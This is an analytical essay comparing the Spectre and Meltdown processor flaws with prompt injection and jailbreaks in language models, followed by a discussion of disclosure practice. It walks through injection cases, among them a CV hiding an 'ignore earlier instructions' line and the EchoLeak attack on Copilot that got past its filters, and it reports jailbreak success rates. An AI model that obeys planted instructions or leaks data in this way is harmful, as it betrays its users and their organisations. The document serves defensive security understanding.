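# Responding to design weaknesses in AI models: lessons from the Spectre and Meltdown processor flaws

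## How processors and language models came to have weaknesses that no patch removes

Spectre and Meltdown are two weaknesses in computer processors that researchers made public on January 3, 2018. Either one can let a program read data that belongs to other programs or to the operating system, including passwords and encryption keys. Most security flaws come from a mistake in one piece of software, which its maker corrects with an update. These two came from the way almost every fast processor worked, and no update could change the silicon. The makers of chips, operating systems and browsers instead issued mitigations, which make an attack less likely or less damaging but leave its cause in place.

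Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, now face a similar problem. Prompt injection and jailbreaks succeed because of how the models take in text and how developers train them, and nobody has yet found a permanent fix for either attack. A design-level vulnerability class is a family of weaknesses that share a cause in how a system is meant to work, and its members are called variants. The chip industry has dealt with such a class since 2017.

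### How a processor guesses, and what it leaves behind

A processor is much faster than main memory. Suppose a program contains the instruction "if the customer has paid, ship the order", and the record of payment is in main memory. *Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018) puts the wait for such a value at up to several hundred clock cycles, long enough for the processor to do a lot of other work.

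So the processor predicts which way the fork will go, largely from how the same fork went before. It saves a checkpoint of its registers, the small stores that hold the values in use, and runs ahead along the predicted path. When the real value arrives, the processor checks the prediction against it. If the prediction was right, the processor keeps the results, and the program has saved time. Otherwise it restores the checkpoint and takes the other path, having lost little more time than it would have lost by waiting. This technique, called speculative execution, speeds programs up because the predictions are usually right. *Meltdown and Spectre in three minutes*, an explainer from the Linux company Red Hat, puts their accuracy at often more than 99%.

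Red Hat compares the process to a coffee shop. A regular customer orders the same drink every morning, so the baristas start making it when she comes in. One day she wants something else, so they throw the drink away and make the new one, wasting a little coffee. But suppose her usual drink takes oat milk, which the shop keeps in a back storeroom, and the carton a barista fetched for it is still on the counter. The next person in line asks for oat milk, gets it at once, and can work out what the regular normally drinks.

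In a processor the counter is the cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. Trail of Bits' *An accessible overview of Meltdown and Spectre, part 1* (2018) gives access times of roughly 1 to 3 nanoseconds for the cache and about 100 for main memory, so a program can tell which of the two an item came from by timing its own reads. When a processor abandons a wrong guess, it restores the registers but does not undo changes to the cache. If the abandoned work fetched one item when a secret bit was 0 and a different item when it was 1, the timing of a later read reveals the bit. By repeating the process, an attacker can recover a whole password or region of memory.

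A path like this, which leaks information through a by-product such as timing, is called a side channel. Side channels are older than modern chips. *This is How You Lose the Transient Execution War* (Randal, 2023) describes a case from 1956, when Peter Wright of the British security service MI5 bugged a telephone next to a cipher machine in the Egyptian embassy in London. The clicks the machine made as the clerk set it each morning revealed enough of the settings to break the cipher. In 2017, researchers found a way to make a processor leak information through a side channel on demand. Attacks that exploit work a processor starts and then discards are called transient execution attacks, and Meltdown and Spectre were the first of them.

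### Meltdown and Spectre

Meltdown breaks the isolation between ordinary programs and the kernel, the core of the operating system, which can access everything on the machine. The hardware enforces this isolation with a permission setting on each page of memory. Operating systems used to include the kernel's memory in every program's address space to make switching between program and kernel faster, and they relied on the permission setting to keep programs from accessing it.

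*Meltdown* (Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues, 2020) traced the leak to the timing of the permission check. Modern processors run instructions out of order, starting each one as soon as its inputs are ready. On the affected chips, when a program asked for a kernel value it had no right to read, the processor loaded the value and used it in further steps before raising an exception. It then correctly cancelled all of those steps, but the cache still held a trace.

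The consequences were severe because the attack did not depend on a software bug. Lipp and colleagues read memory at 3.2 to 503 kibibytes per second, depending on the machine, and the attack worked against every major operating system of the time. On a shared server, an attacker could read other customers' memory. Most Intel processors, all of IBM's Power line and some Arm-based designs had the weakness. AMD's processors did not, so designers could have chosen to build fast processors without the late check.

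Spectre doesn't depend on a late permission check, because its victim is a program that is allowed to read the secret. Predictors base their guesses on past program behavior, and programs running on the same processor can affect one another's predictions. An attacker can use this to cause a wrong guess in the victim program. The victim then briefly runs steps that no correct run would include, uses its own secrets in them, and leaves traces in the cache that the attacker can detect by timing. The processor discards the steps, and the program continues with correct output.

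Careful programming therefore did not protect against Spectre. The discoverers' public website, *Meltdown and Spectre*, warns that the attack works on error-free programs that follow best practice, and that the recommended safety checks can even make a program more exposed. This is because each check is a fork in the program, where the processor guesses which path to take.

Kocher and colleagues confirmed the weakness on Intel and AMD chips and on Arm-based phone processors, and showed that code on a web page could read data from the browser running it. Horn (2018), of Google's vulnerability research team Project Zero, tested one of the variants from inside a virtual machine, the kind of isolated, software-based computer that cloud companies rent out. On one Intel server processor, he read the host machine's kernel memory at about 1,500 bytes per second, which is slow but enough to steal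 something as short as an encryption key.

Moving the kernel's memory out of ordinary programs' address space largely blocks Meltdown but does nothing against Spectre. Chip designers can now avoid Meltdown with a fairly small loss of speed, as Randal reports, while no countermeasure in wide use has stopped Spectre. Designers can prevent Meltdown by moving a permission check earlier, but Spectre exploits a processor's wrong guesses, and they cannot build a processor that guesses only when it will be right.

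### A feature that worked as intended

On the day of disclosure, Intel said in a statement that the attacks gathered data from devices "operating as designed" and that reports of a "bug" or a "flaw" were incorrect. The company had an obvious interest in that wording. Randal agrees that the features work as their designers intended but still calls them flawed because of how the designers implemented them.

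Much of the disagreement goes away once one looks at what a processor is specified to do. The instruction set architecture, the formal description that programmers rely on, defines the results a program will get. It leaves out the caches and predictors, whose contents affect how fast a program runs but not its answers. By that standard, a processor that discards a wrong guess and restores its registers has made no error. Kocher and colleagues note that designers had assumed wrong guesses to be harmless for this reason. They argue that a sound solution would need new processor designs and a new specification that defines for hardware and software makers what a chip may and may not leak.

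Nobody had written such a specification because for decades nobody measured that property. Randal traces the features from the 1960s, when IBM built out-of-order execution into its 360/91 computer, to the mid-1980s, by which time work on branch prediction had matured. In their papers, researchers of the period measured speed and gave security little or no attention. Randal excuses the pioneers, who finished their work decades before anyone considered attacks through a cache, but is much harder on their successors. By the mid-2000s one researcher, Percival, had pointed out the risk of combining speculation with shared caches. Manion (2018), an analyst at the CERT Coordination Center, which helps researchers and companies handle newly found vulnerabilities, gives an earlier date. *Written Testimony of Art Manion*, submitted to the US Senate, states that a discussion of these security issues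 was in print in 1995. The industry had these warnings but no working attack to make them urgent.

### One stream of tokens

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, adds it to the text so far, and predicts again. Developers first train a model on a huge body of text and then train it to hold conversations, but the basic operation stays the same. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for programmers who build on such models, explains that all of them, chat-trained or not, continue a sequence of tokens.

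The text given to a model usually comes from several people. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), a paper from OpenAI, distinguishes the types of message this text contains. The system message carries the application developer's instructions and limits. User messages carry the user's requests. Tool outputs bring in outside material, such as search results, and may contain text written by anyone. A program joins these pieces into one sequence, with special marker tokens to show where each begins, and the model continues the sequence.

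The markers do not enforce a separation, because the model processes them as further tokens and has to learn from training what they imply. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to the first step, where the model converts each token to a list of numbers called an embedding. The word "approve" gets the same embedding whether the developer or a stranger wrote it, so the model has to infer from context which words are instructions and which are only material to work on.

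Zverev and colleagues then tried to build the missing distinction between instructions and data into the model. Their method leaves the embeddings of instructions alone and rotates those of data by 90 degrees, turning each pair of numbers (x, y) into (−y, x). The same word therefore enters the model in a different form depending on whether it is part of an instruction or part of the data. After ordinary training, with no examples of attacks, the altered models were better at telling the two apart, and planted instructions succeeded less often. The average share of attacks that succeeded fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one standard benchmark, but only from 45% to 36% on another. The models had 7 to 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and were tested in single exchanges. The results suggest that the missing distinction is part of the cause, but that adding it at the input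 leaves many attacks working.

Models' internal representations help to explain why. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how models internally represent the source of a passage and found that the official labels do not reliably determine that representation. Across 1,000 attempts to make an AI agent leak data, the attack worked about 2% of the time where the measured confusion over sources was lowest and 70% of the time where it was highest. Developers have been training models to respect the labels since at least 2024, but in June 2026 *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* still reported the common diagnosis that models have no mechanism for telling instructions from data.

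Wallace and colleagues compare a model without such a mechanism to an operating system that treats every instruction as though it came from the kernel. They point out that making models ignore all instructions from less privileged sources would stop prompt injection but would also ruin much of what makes the models useful. Someone who asks an assistant to deal with a colleague's email, for example, may want it to do exactly what the email asks. Developers set out to build models that can act on instructions in ordinary language, wherever those instructions appear.

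### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that a language model follows as if it were an instruction. The injection is indirect when the text arrives in a web page, email, file or tool result, and the person it harms may never see the text.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives a harmless example. A recruiter uses a model to judge whether CVs meet the requirements of a job, and one applicant adds hidden text to his CV telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve him for interview. A person who found the text would treat it as information about the applicant, but the model receives it in the same stream as the developer's instructions and may comply. David C writes that the model contains no "data" and no "instructions", only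 a next token to predict, and he therefore doubts that anyone will ever stop prompt injection completely.

An undeserved interview is a small harm, but the potential harm grows with what the model can do. Ye and colleagues cite a demonstration in which an emailed invitation let attackers locate the target, extract data and switch on a boiler. The weakness was the same as in the CV case, but this assistant had access to accounts and devices.

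A jailbreak is a user input that gets a model to give help it was trained to refuse. The user is the attacker, and there may be no third party or hidden text. Wallace and colleagues observe that a jailbreak often contradicts none of the model's earlier instructions. It targets the behaviour that the developer trained into the model. Usage varies in borderline cases, and Ye and colleagues count some jailbreaks as prompt injections because the user's text passes for something with more authority.

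Jailbreaks are possible because refusal training has no step that finds dangerous knowledge in a model and removes it. In its first round of training, a model absorbs whatever its text contained, including dangerous chemistry. The developer later trains it on examples of how to respond, including refusals of harmful requests. These examples make a refusal the likely continuation of such a request.

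There is indirect but strong evidence that models that refuse harmful requests still contain the information needed to answer them. Ye and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to six OpenAI models from 2025. When asked plainly, the models complied at most 4% of the time. Under an attack the researchers devised, compliance rose to between 17% and 52% for the three GPT-5 models and to more than 80% for the other three. The attack gave the models a pretext for answering but did not supply the answers, so the models must already have contained whatever they produced. The compliance rates do not show how accurate or dangerous those answers were.

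### What the two cases share

The weaknesses in processors and language models came with the features customers paid for: speed in processors, and the ability to take requests in plain language in models. A processor saves time by guessing which instructions to run next, so one that never guessed would be safe from Spectre but idle much of the time. Similarly, a language model would be safe from injected instructions if it never acted on what it read, but it would be of little use as an assistant.

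In both cases, people also relied on a boundary that they took for granted. Manion told the Senate that the separation between running programs was there to ensure that one user could not read another's memory, and cloud computing depends on it because many customers share one machine. According to David C, application developers put their own instructions and a stranger's text into one prompt, then treat the answer as if the two were firmly separated. But the processor did have a boundary, which held for every result that a program could officially see and leaked only through timing. Nobody had built such a boundary inside a language model, so the AI developer starts from a worse position than Intel did.

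The weaknesses were also discovered after the systems were already in wide use. Kocher and colleagues reported that the vulnerable processors were in billions of devices, which their owners were not going to replace right away. Language models reached millions of users while research on separating instructions from data was still in its early stages. David C says the industry is embedding the models in most applications, and he expects a wave of breaches if those applications are not designed with prompt injection in mind.

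## Telling a design weakness from a bug

When a researcher reports an attack on a product, the developer has to work out whether it exploits a bug or a design weakness. Fixing a bug ends the problem, but a design weakness requires the developer to plan for attacks that nobody has found yet. The two can look the same at first because each is reported as a single demonstration against one product.

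Four questions help to tell them apart:

1. Is the component doing what its designers meant it to do?
2. Do new variants appear after each fix?
3. Does the weakness recur in systems that different teams built independently?
4. Would a fix at the root remove a function that users want?

Answering yes to all four questions suggests a design-level vulnerability class. In real cases the answers are often mixed, and weighing them requires knowing why each question is useful and how it can mislead.

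A bug is a gap between what the designers intended a component to do and what it does, and a repair closes that gap. A component that already works as intended has no such gap. For this reason, *Spectre is here to stay* (Mcilroy, Sevcik and colleagues, 2019) describes the speculative leaks in processors as "fundamental design flaws" rather than bugs. But a company under criticism has a strong incentive to say that its product works as designed, and a design can itself contain an avoidable mistake.

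A stream of new variants suggests that earlier fixes blocked particular paths and missed the cause. This evidence comes late, because there is no history of variants when the first report arrives. Developers can get it sooner by searching for variants themselves. *A Systematic Evaluation of Transient Execution Attacks and Defenses* (Canella, Van Bulck and colleagues, 2018) sorted the known processor attacks into a tree by what triggers them, then looked for attacks in the empty branches. The search found six overlooked attacks, two of the Meltdown type and four new ways to prepare a Spectre attack.

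Recurrence matters because one team's coding slip seldom turns up in another team's product. A weakness that appears in both probably comes from something the teams share, which may be a design idea, borrowed code or a bad habit. Teams can drop a bad habit, but whether they can drop a design idea depends on what users would lose. For planning, what users would lose is the most useful of the four questions, because it separates weaknesses that the next generation of products can avoid from those that developers will have to live with.

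### Why Meltdown proved tractable and Spectre did not

Meltdown fits much of the description of a design-level class of weakness. The affected chips gave programs the results their specification promised, and they came from several makers. Randal lists later variants that got past other permission checks, including those on read-only memory, on the protected enclaves in Intel chips and on register values left over from another program. One variant worked on AMD processors, which had been immune to the original attack.

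Yet designers could remove the cause of Meltdown by checking permission first, which Randal calls "fairly simple". The processor may still report the error late, as long as no later step can use the forbidden data. Intel eventually made forbidden reads return zero. Users lose nothing they want, because no legitimate program needs a value it has no right to read. Randal adds that although a fix is possible, not every chip necessarily has it, and that only Arm appeared to have formally proved some of its processors safe from Meltdown.

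Spectre offers no single place to put such a check, because it arises from how instructions affect one another, whereas Meltdown arises within one instruction. A Spectre attacker needs a predictor to mislead and a shared part of the processor where the victim will leave a trace. According to Randal, potentially any predictor and any shared part will do, so a defence that closes one combination leaves the rest open. Retpoline, an early software defence, steered certain jumps away from a predictor that attackers could mislead and relied on another that they supposedly could not, but later research showed that they could mislead that one too. Researchers were still finding variants in 2026, when *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks* (Kovacs, 2026) reported one found by the research group VUSec.

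The only approach that has eliminated every variant of Spectre is to stop speculative execution altogether. It is uncertain how much this would slow processors. Randal points out that most papers dismiss the idea without measuring the slowdown, and that the few that measured it found losses comparable to those from other Spectre mitigations.

Mcilroy and colleagues, who worked on the engine that runs web page code in Google's Chrome browser, give a more general reason to treat Spectre as a design weakness. They model a processor as having a visible state, which programs can inspect, and a hidden state, which includes the caches and predictors. Many hidden states can correspond to the same visible one. For example, a program reads a stored 7 as 7 whether the value is in the cache or in main memory. A program can therefore record a secret bit in which hidden state the processor is in, and anyone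 with a clock can recover the bit if the two states run at different speeds. This argument applies to any machine that takes shortcuts depending on hidden state and lets programs time them, even if the chip contains no mistake.

Mcilroy and colleagues also tried to solve the problem in practice. A browser runs code from strangers, and Chrome had relied on the rules of the programming language to stop that code from reading other data in the same process (a running program with its own memory). They showed that hostile code could read all of the memory in its process despite those rules, and concluded that no comprehensive software mitigation was known. ITPro's *Spectre vulnerabilities cannot be mitigated by software alone* quotes them as writing that one variant "defeats everything we can think of". Chrome's developers stopped depending on the language for secrecy and moved to isolation between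 processes. The finding is therefore a little narrower than the ITPro headline, since software could not remove the leak from the hardware of the day but could still limit how much data an attacker could reach.

Stronger evidence of recurrence came in August 2026. RISC-V is an open instruction set on which any company can base a processor, and many people thought the RISC-V chips on sale were too simple to be vulnerable to Spectre. *Spectre on RISC-V Silicon* (2026) found that every commercially available RISC-V chip that runs instructions out of order, from SiFive and T-Head, was vulnerable. According to SC Media's *Spectre vulnerabilities found on commercial RISC-V chips* (2026), the researchers, from the CISPA Helmholtz Center and KU Leuven, demonstrated every major type of Spectre and read kernel memory on one chip at 338 bytes per second.

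The newer companies had adopted the same speculative techniques as the older ones, so the designs were not fully independent. If the technique causes the weakness, one would expect chips that share the technique to share the weakness. Because people believed these chips were safe, compilers, operating systems and applications largely lacked mitigations, which made the practical result worse than a repeat of 2018. RISC-V also lacked a dedicated instruction for halting speculation, and SC Media notes that defences built for other processors do not transfer directly.

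### Why prompt injection is not like SQL injection

David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre argues that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is dangerous, because it encourages developers to expect the same kind of fix. Many security professionals first understand prompt injection as a new form of SQL injection, which they already know how to fix. SQL is a language for querying databases. If an application pastes whatever a visitor types into a query, a visitor who types SQL instead of a name may get the database to run it. In both attacks, a system treats outside data as an instruction.

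He starts with the database. The database engine carries out instructions, and it stores data or uses it in queries. Because the engine treats the two differently, a developer can enforce the difference. In a parameterised query, the application sends the command with blanks in it and sends the visitor's text separately to fill them. The engine will never run that text as a command, whatever it contains. This removes the cause of the problem, so no part of the system has to recognise an attack.

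A language model continues text without any built-in distinction between instructions and data. Developers can train it to rank instructions above data, mark which passages are data, or run a detector over incoming text. David C objects that all of these methods impose a distinction on a technology that does not make one. Each method also relies on a judgement about a passage, and an attacker can look for wording that leads to the wrong one.

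David C therefore proposes a different comparison, the confused deputy, which is a program whose privileges can be exploited by someone who lacks them. An ordinary confused deputy can be fixed, for instance by having it check on whose behalf it is acting. He calls a language model "inherently confusable" because nobody can add a reliable check of this kind inside the model, and he recommends making attacks less likely and reducing the harm they could do. Canella and colleagues had already used the same comparison for Spectre, whose victim is a program that is allowed to read the secret.

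On the four questions, prompt injection looks much more like Spectre than like Meltdown. The model is continuing text, as its developers intended. Attackers keep finding new wordings, and models from competing companies share the weakness. In June 2026, Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the security organisation OWASP, still called it an unsolved architectural problem (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). The crude way to fix the root cause, making the model ignore every instruction in outside text, would remove something users want.

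Jailbreaks are also a design weakness, but for a different reason. Chatbot users are supposed to give instructions, so even a perfect boundary between instructions and data would not stop them from asking for something harmful. The root fix would be to remove the dangerous knowledge from the model, but a model without any chemistry that could do harm would also be less useful to chemists.

### How far the impossibility arguments go

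David C is right to hedge his conclusion with "may never" and "I'd argue", because there is a serious case against it. Zverev and colleagues sharply reduced attack success on one benchmark by rotating embeddings, and Ye and colleagues found that attacks seldom worked where a model was least confused about the source of a passage. If developers can keep that confusion low in most situations, attacks may rarely succeed even if the weakness can never be fully removed.

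The possibility of repeated attempts weakens this reply but does not refute it. If an attack succeeds 2% of the time and attempts are independent, someone who can try 50 times has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. A low success rate therefore protects much better when each attempt takes substantial money or effort, or is easy to notice.

The other objection is that current architectures are not the only possible ones. Several papers offer formal proofs that some kind of defence cannot be perfect, and their assumptions matter as much as their conclusions. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, begin with how well anyone could tell, from a model's internal representation of some text, whether the text came from a trusted source. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest possible error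 rate is

P = ½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how different the two sets of representations are. It is 0 if they have the same distribution and 1 if they do not overlap at all, so with any overlap some error is unavoidable. Pant and colleagues then show that untrusted text feeds into the same computation that decides whether the model refuses a request or uses a tool. Finally, they argue that a finite amount of training cannot guarantee the same decision for every one of the endless ways to encode a request.

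This proves less than the word "impossible" suggests. An unavoidable error can be small, and at a total variation distance of 0.98 it is 1%. Shared vocabulary guarantees the overlap only where tokens enter the model. Pant and colleagues assume that it also exists in the deeper layers, where decisions take shape. Their security property also differs from what most people would consider protection against prompt injection. It requires a model's decisions to depend on the meaning of outside text and never on its encoding. A model that obeyed a planted instruction in every possible wording would meet that requirement but give no protection against the attack.

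The paper also lists three kinds of design that its theorem doesn't cover: models with separate encoders for trusted and untrusted text, models whose structure blocks untrusted text from influencing control decisions, and systems in which a program outside the model authorises each action. Anyone looking for a root fix would start with these designs.

In *The Defense Trilemma*, Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) give a computer-checked proof of a different result, about wrappers, which are programs that rewrite a prompt before it reaches the model. No wrapper can change similar prompts in similar ways, leave safe prompts untouched and make every output safe all at once. The difficulty arises with a prompt exactly on the edge of the safe region. There are safe prompts arbitrarily close to it, and the wrapper leaves all of those unchanged. If the wrapper's behaviour never jumps, it has to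 leave the edge prompt unchanged too.

The basic theorem guarantees only that some borderline prompt gets through. Under further assumptions about how steeply the danger rises beyond the borderline, it guarantees that a whole region of unsafe prompts gets through. The proof requires that prompts form one connected space. A developer can avoid the result by giving up one of the other conditions, for example by using a filter that blocks suspicious prompts outright. Bhatt and colleagues state that their result does not rule out better training or a new architecture.

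*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) argues that filters on a model's inputs or outputs face computational barriers to catching all harmful content. The result depends on standard cryptographic assumptions, roughly that some problems are too hard for any practical computer to solve.

The proofs make it unreasonable to expect a filter, or more training of the same kind of model, to end the problem completely, though none of this evidence shows that language models must always be open to injection. The working assumption David C recommends is the right one for developers shipping products on today's models, and it is worth revisiting when the architecture changes.

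### EchoLeak: a bug on top of a design weakness

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can search an employee's email and company files. In January 2025 the security company Aim Security privately reported that an outsider could email an employee and later receive confidential data from Copilot, without the employee clicking on anything. The flaw, called EchoLeak, is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

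Prompt injection was only one part of the attack. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how the attack also got past three of Microsoft's safeguards: a classifier meant to detect injected instructions, a filter meant to remove outside links from Copilot's answers, and a browser rule meant to limit which sites the answers could contact. The link filter and the browser rule were conventional software, and Microsoft could close the gaps in them without solving prompt injection. It deployed a fix on its servers in May 2025, before the public announcement in June, and reported no sign that anyone had used the attack against customers.

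Fixing EchoLeak did not end leaks of this kind. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier attack on the same product, discovered in February 2024, in which a malicious email got Copilot to collect data from the inbox and put it in a link for the user to click. Microsoft fixed that in July 2024, and about six months later Aim Security had an attack that needed no click. The *Compositional Threat Analysis* also covers ShadowLeak, reported in June 2025, which took data from a Gmail inbox through OpenAI's ChatGPT Deep Research. OpenAI fixed it, and again there was no public evidence of victims.

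EchoLeak involved both a design weakness, which led the model to act on the email, and bugs, which let data leave the company. Classifying the whole incident as one or the other is therefore not useful.

### Whisper Leak: a side channel in AI services

Some weaknesses in AI services are technically closer to Spectre. Chatbots usually stream their answers, sending words as the model produces them. Encryption hides the words from anyone watching the network, but not the size and timing of the packets. In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether those patterns reveal the topic of a conversation. They sent 28 models questions about the legality of money laundering and thousands of questions about other subjects, then trained classifiers to pick out the money-laundering conversations from the encrypted traffic.

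McDonald and Bar Or projected that, for 17 of the models, an eavesdropper could identify 5 to 20% of the conversations on a target topic with no false alarms, even with 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one on the topic. They extrapolated this from a controlled test, and real traffic would be messier. They trace the leak to models that produce text piece by piece, services that stream it, and encryption that preserves its length, and they call it "not an implementation flaw in individual systems".

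McDonald and Bar Or tried three mitigations: adding random padding to each piece, grouping several tokens together, and mixing in fake packets. The mitigations worked unusually badly on versions of GPT-4o mini, where each lowered the classifier's score only from about 98% to between 93% and 95%. Grouping tokens worked much better on most of the other models tested. The researchers think padding probably makes the attack impractical with current techniques, though better ones could change that.

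Researchers keep finding other side channels. Schneier's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* quotes work on speculative decoding, in which a service guesses several tokens ahead to save time. By monitoring traffic patterns, the researchers could identify which of 50 prompts a user had sent. Their accuracy was over 75% for all four methods they tested at a low-randomness setting. Engineers had again made a system faster by having it guess, and the guesses affected what an outsider could observe.

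Unlike prompt injection, the traffic leak has a known strong remedy, which is to send packets of one size at a fixed rate. That would use much more bandwidth and delay the answers, so providers have preferred weaker measures. The table compares the four cases.

| Case | Works as intended? | New variants after fixes? | Recurs in independent systems? | Root fix removes something users want? | Classification |
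|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meltdown | Results were correct, but the permission check came too late | Yes | Yes, though AMD avoided the original | No | Design error that new chips can remove |
| Spectre | Yes | Yes, still in 2026 | Yes, including RISC-V | Yes, speed | Design weakness |
| EchoLeak | The model did, the link filter and browser rule did not | Other leaks followed an earlier Copilot fix | Similar leak in ChatGPT | No for the exit paths, yes for the injection | Fixable bugs on top of a design weakness |
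| Whisper Leak | Yes | Related side channels keep appearing | Yes, across many providers | Partly, as it makes streaming slower and costlier | Design weakness with a strong but expensive remedy |

### What goes wrong when developers misclassify

One error is to announce a mitigation as a fix when it blocks only one path. After the Whisper Leak disclosure, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI deployed mitigations, and iTnews reported this under the headline *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics*. McDonald and Bar Or had found that none of the mitigations they tested removed the leak entirely. Someone whose safety depends on keeping a conversation private could take "plug" to mean the leak was gone and run a risk the researchers would not have advised.

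Chip engineers have made the same mistake. Canella and colleagues carried out attacks that patches already in use should have stopped, and they criticised defences that blocked one route for leaked data without addressing the cause of the leak. With prompt injection, vendors often make the mistake in their sales claims. David C tells buyers to beware of any product advertised as able to "stop" it and to prefer suppliers who can explain how they reduce it.

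The opposite error is to treat a fixable bug as an unavoidable weakness. Intel said of both Meltdown and Spectre that its chips worked as designed. This was true in a narrow sense, but AMD's processors already showed that the original Meltdown was avoidable. Microsoft could similarly have answered the EchoLeak report by saying, truthfully, that nobody knows how to prevent prompt injection, and left the gaps in its link filter and browser rule open even though it could fix them.

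A developer is less likely to make either error if it applies the four questions to each step of an attack separately. In EchoLeak, that would have meant one answer each for the model that followed the email, the link filter and the browser rule, and an immediate repair for the two that had an ordinary fix.

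## Telling the right people before the public knows

A developer who has worked out which parts of an attack exploit bugs and which exploit design weaknesses knows roughly who else to tell. The people who can fix or contain each problem often work for different companies. A public announcement would reach all of them at once, but it would also reach attackers, who could start immediately while defenders were still building protections.

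Coordinated disclosure is the usual way around this. The finder reports the weakness privately to those who can fix it, and everyone publishes together once defences are ready. The agreed period of secrecy is called an embargo. Manion, of the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), told the US Senate in July 2018 that the process was "largely a solved problem" when it involved one researcher and one company. Meltdown and Spectre involved dozens of organisations, and he said disclosure on that scale "remains unsolved".

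### The embargo of 2017

Google's Project Zero reported the weaknesses to Intel, AMD and Arm on June 1, 2017. Google's standard policy allows 90 days before publication, so the deadline would have been the end of August. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel, AMD, Google Respond To US Government Meltdown/Spectre Inquiry*, the companies and Google agreed that the problem was too big to handle in that time and postponed publication to January 9, 2018.

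Google itself was the first organisation to miss the news. Its Project Zero team avoids giving the rest of the company early warning of other companies' flaws, so it had told only the chip makers. In its email, the team explained this and said that the chip makers were now responsible for telling anyone else. A Google engineer recounted in TechTarget's *Meltdown and Spectre disclosure suffered "extraordinary miscommunication"* (2018) that the chip makers overlooked this explanation, which came about a third of the way through. They notified Microsoft and others but assumed that Google already knew. Google's incident response team found out in mid-July, 45 days after the report.

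Work on web browsers began only in late October, after Microsoft told the group that it had built a working attack through a browser. Until then the chip makers had shared little with one another, and most information went through them to each of the other companies separately. The chip makers, the researchers and a few of the affected companies did not meet in person until early November. TechTarget's *Lessons learned from Meltdown and Spectre disclosure process* (2018) quotes Eric Doerr, of Microsoft's security response centre, calling the meeting a turning point. A Google engineer had explained Retpoline, his defence against one form of Spectre, to Microsoft and other competitors.

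Red Hat officially learned of the flaws at the end of November, about six weeks before the planned public disclosure. Christopher Robinson of Red Hat then had to press to include other commercial Linux companies, even though their engineers helped develop the fixes.

By then, the secret was already getting out. Manion dates the first public information to November 2017. Linux developers post and discuss their code in the open, so anyone could read the patches that moved the kernel's memory out of ordinary programs' address space. The patches reduced performance, and outsiders could reasonably wonder what problem was serious enough to justify them. Speculation reached the press around the new year. On January 3, 2018, Intel responded publicly to the rumours, and Google published its account the same day. Google's *Today's CPU vulnerability* (2018) explained that existing reports and growing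 speculation had raised the risk of exploitation. The embargo ended after 216 days, six days early.

### The people nobody told

The US government learned of the weaknesses when the public did. So did CERT/CC, which had spent 30 years coordinating disclosures of this kind, and many smaller companies whose products needed changes. Congress sent letters to Intel, AMD, Arm, Google, Microsoft, Apple and Amazon asking, among other things, why they had kept the weaknesses secret and whether they had considered the risk to national infrastructure.

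Intel answered that limited disclosure gave the companies time to develop fixes, and that public disclosure would have sped up attackers, perhaps too much for defenders to keep up. It also saw little danger to infrastructure, because there was no evidence that anyone had used the attacks, an attacker had to run code on the target machine, and most infrastructure, as Intel understood it, relied on embedded systems that have no internet access and do not run several programs at once. Google described itself as a neutral finder. It let the affected companies choose whom to tell, and it did not assess the risk from weaknesses in other companies' products. AMD said it had told nobody. Arm pointed out that it licenses designs and makes no chips, so it could not fix the chips itself and had worked with its customers instead.

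Intel's first argument justifies keeping the secret from the public, but not from defenders who could have kept it too. Intel acknowledged telling some partners, whom it did not name, but gave no reason for leaving out the government. It may have been broadly right about infrastructure, but the people who ran the power plants and hospitals did not know that on January 3. Manion reported that many organisations spent considerable effort trying to understand the weaknesses and how far they themselves were affected, and that this drew attention away from security problems that may have been more urgent.

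The letters also show how nobody ended up responsible for telling these people. Google left notification to the chip makers, and the chip makers concentrated on companies that could help with a fix. An electricity company could not fix a processor, so this arrangement left it out, even though it would have to decide what to do on the day of publication.

### What CERT/CC would have done differently

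Manion called the process "reasonably successful" overall. Competitors cooperated, and large companies protected many users through automatic updates. But he criticized the group for putting the prevention of leaks too far ahead of the needs of those who had to defend critical systems.

He proposed telling people in three tiers that follow the supply chain. The first tier is the original makers of the faulty part, in this case Intel, AMD and Arm. The second is companies that build on that part, such as Microsoft, Google and Apple with their operating systems. It also includes companies whose policies don't permit a long embargo, because a coordinator can wait to tell them until shortly before publication. The third tier, which is seldom needed, includes cloud providers, services that distribute patches, and critical infrastructure operators. They may have nothing to fix, but they can prepare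 accurate advice and make sure patches reach people.

A weakness can spread through supply chains vertically or horizontally. In a vertical chain, one company makes the fix and others pass it on in their products, whereas in a horizontal chain many companies have to make their own fixes. Meltdown and Spectre spread both ways, so many more parties had to be ready on the same day.

Manion recommends shorter embargoes when more parties are involved. Companies work at different speeds, and the first to finish usually wants to publish, which exposes customers of those still working. Every additional person is also another possible leak. But a short embargo leaves less time to build complicated fixes. Some early processor patches made computers unstable, which Manion blames partly on a lack of lead time. Telling people in stages eases this conflict by giving months to those who have to design the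 fix and days or weeks to those who only have to prepare for it.

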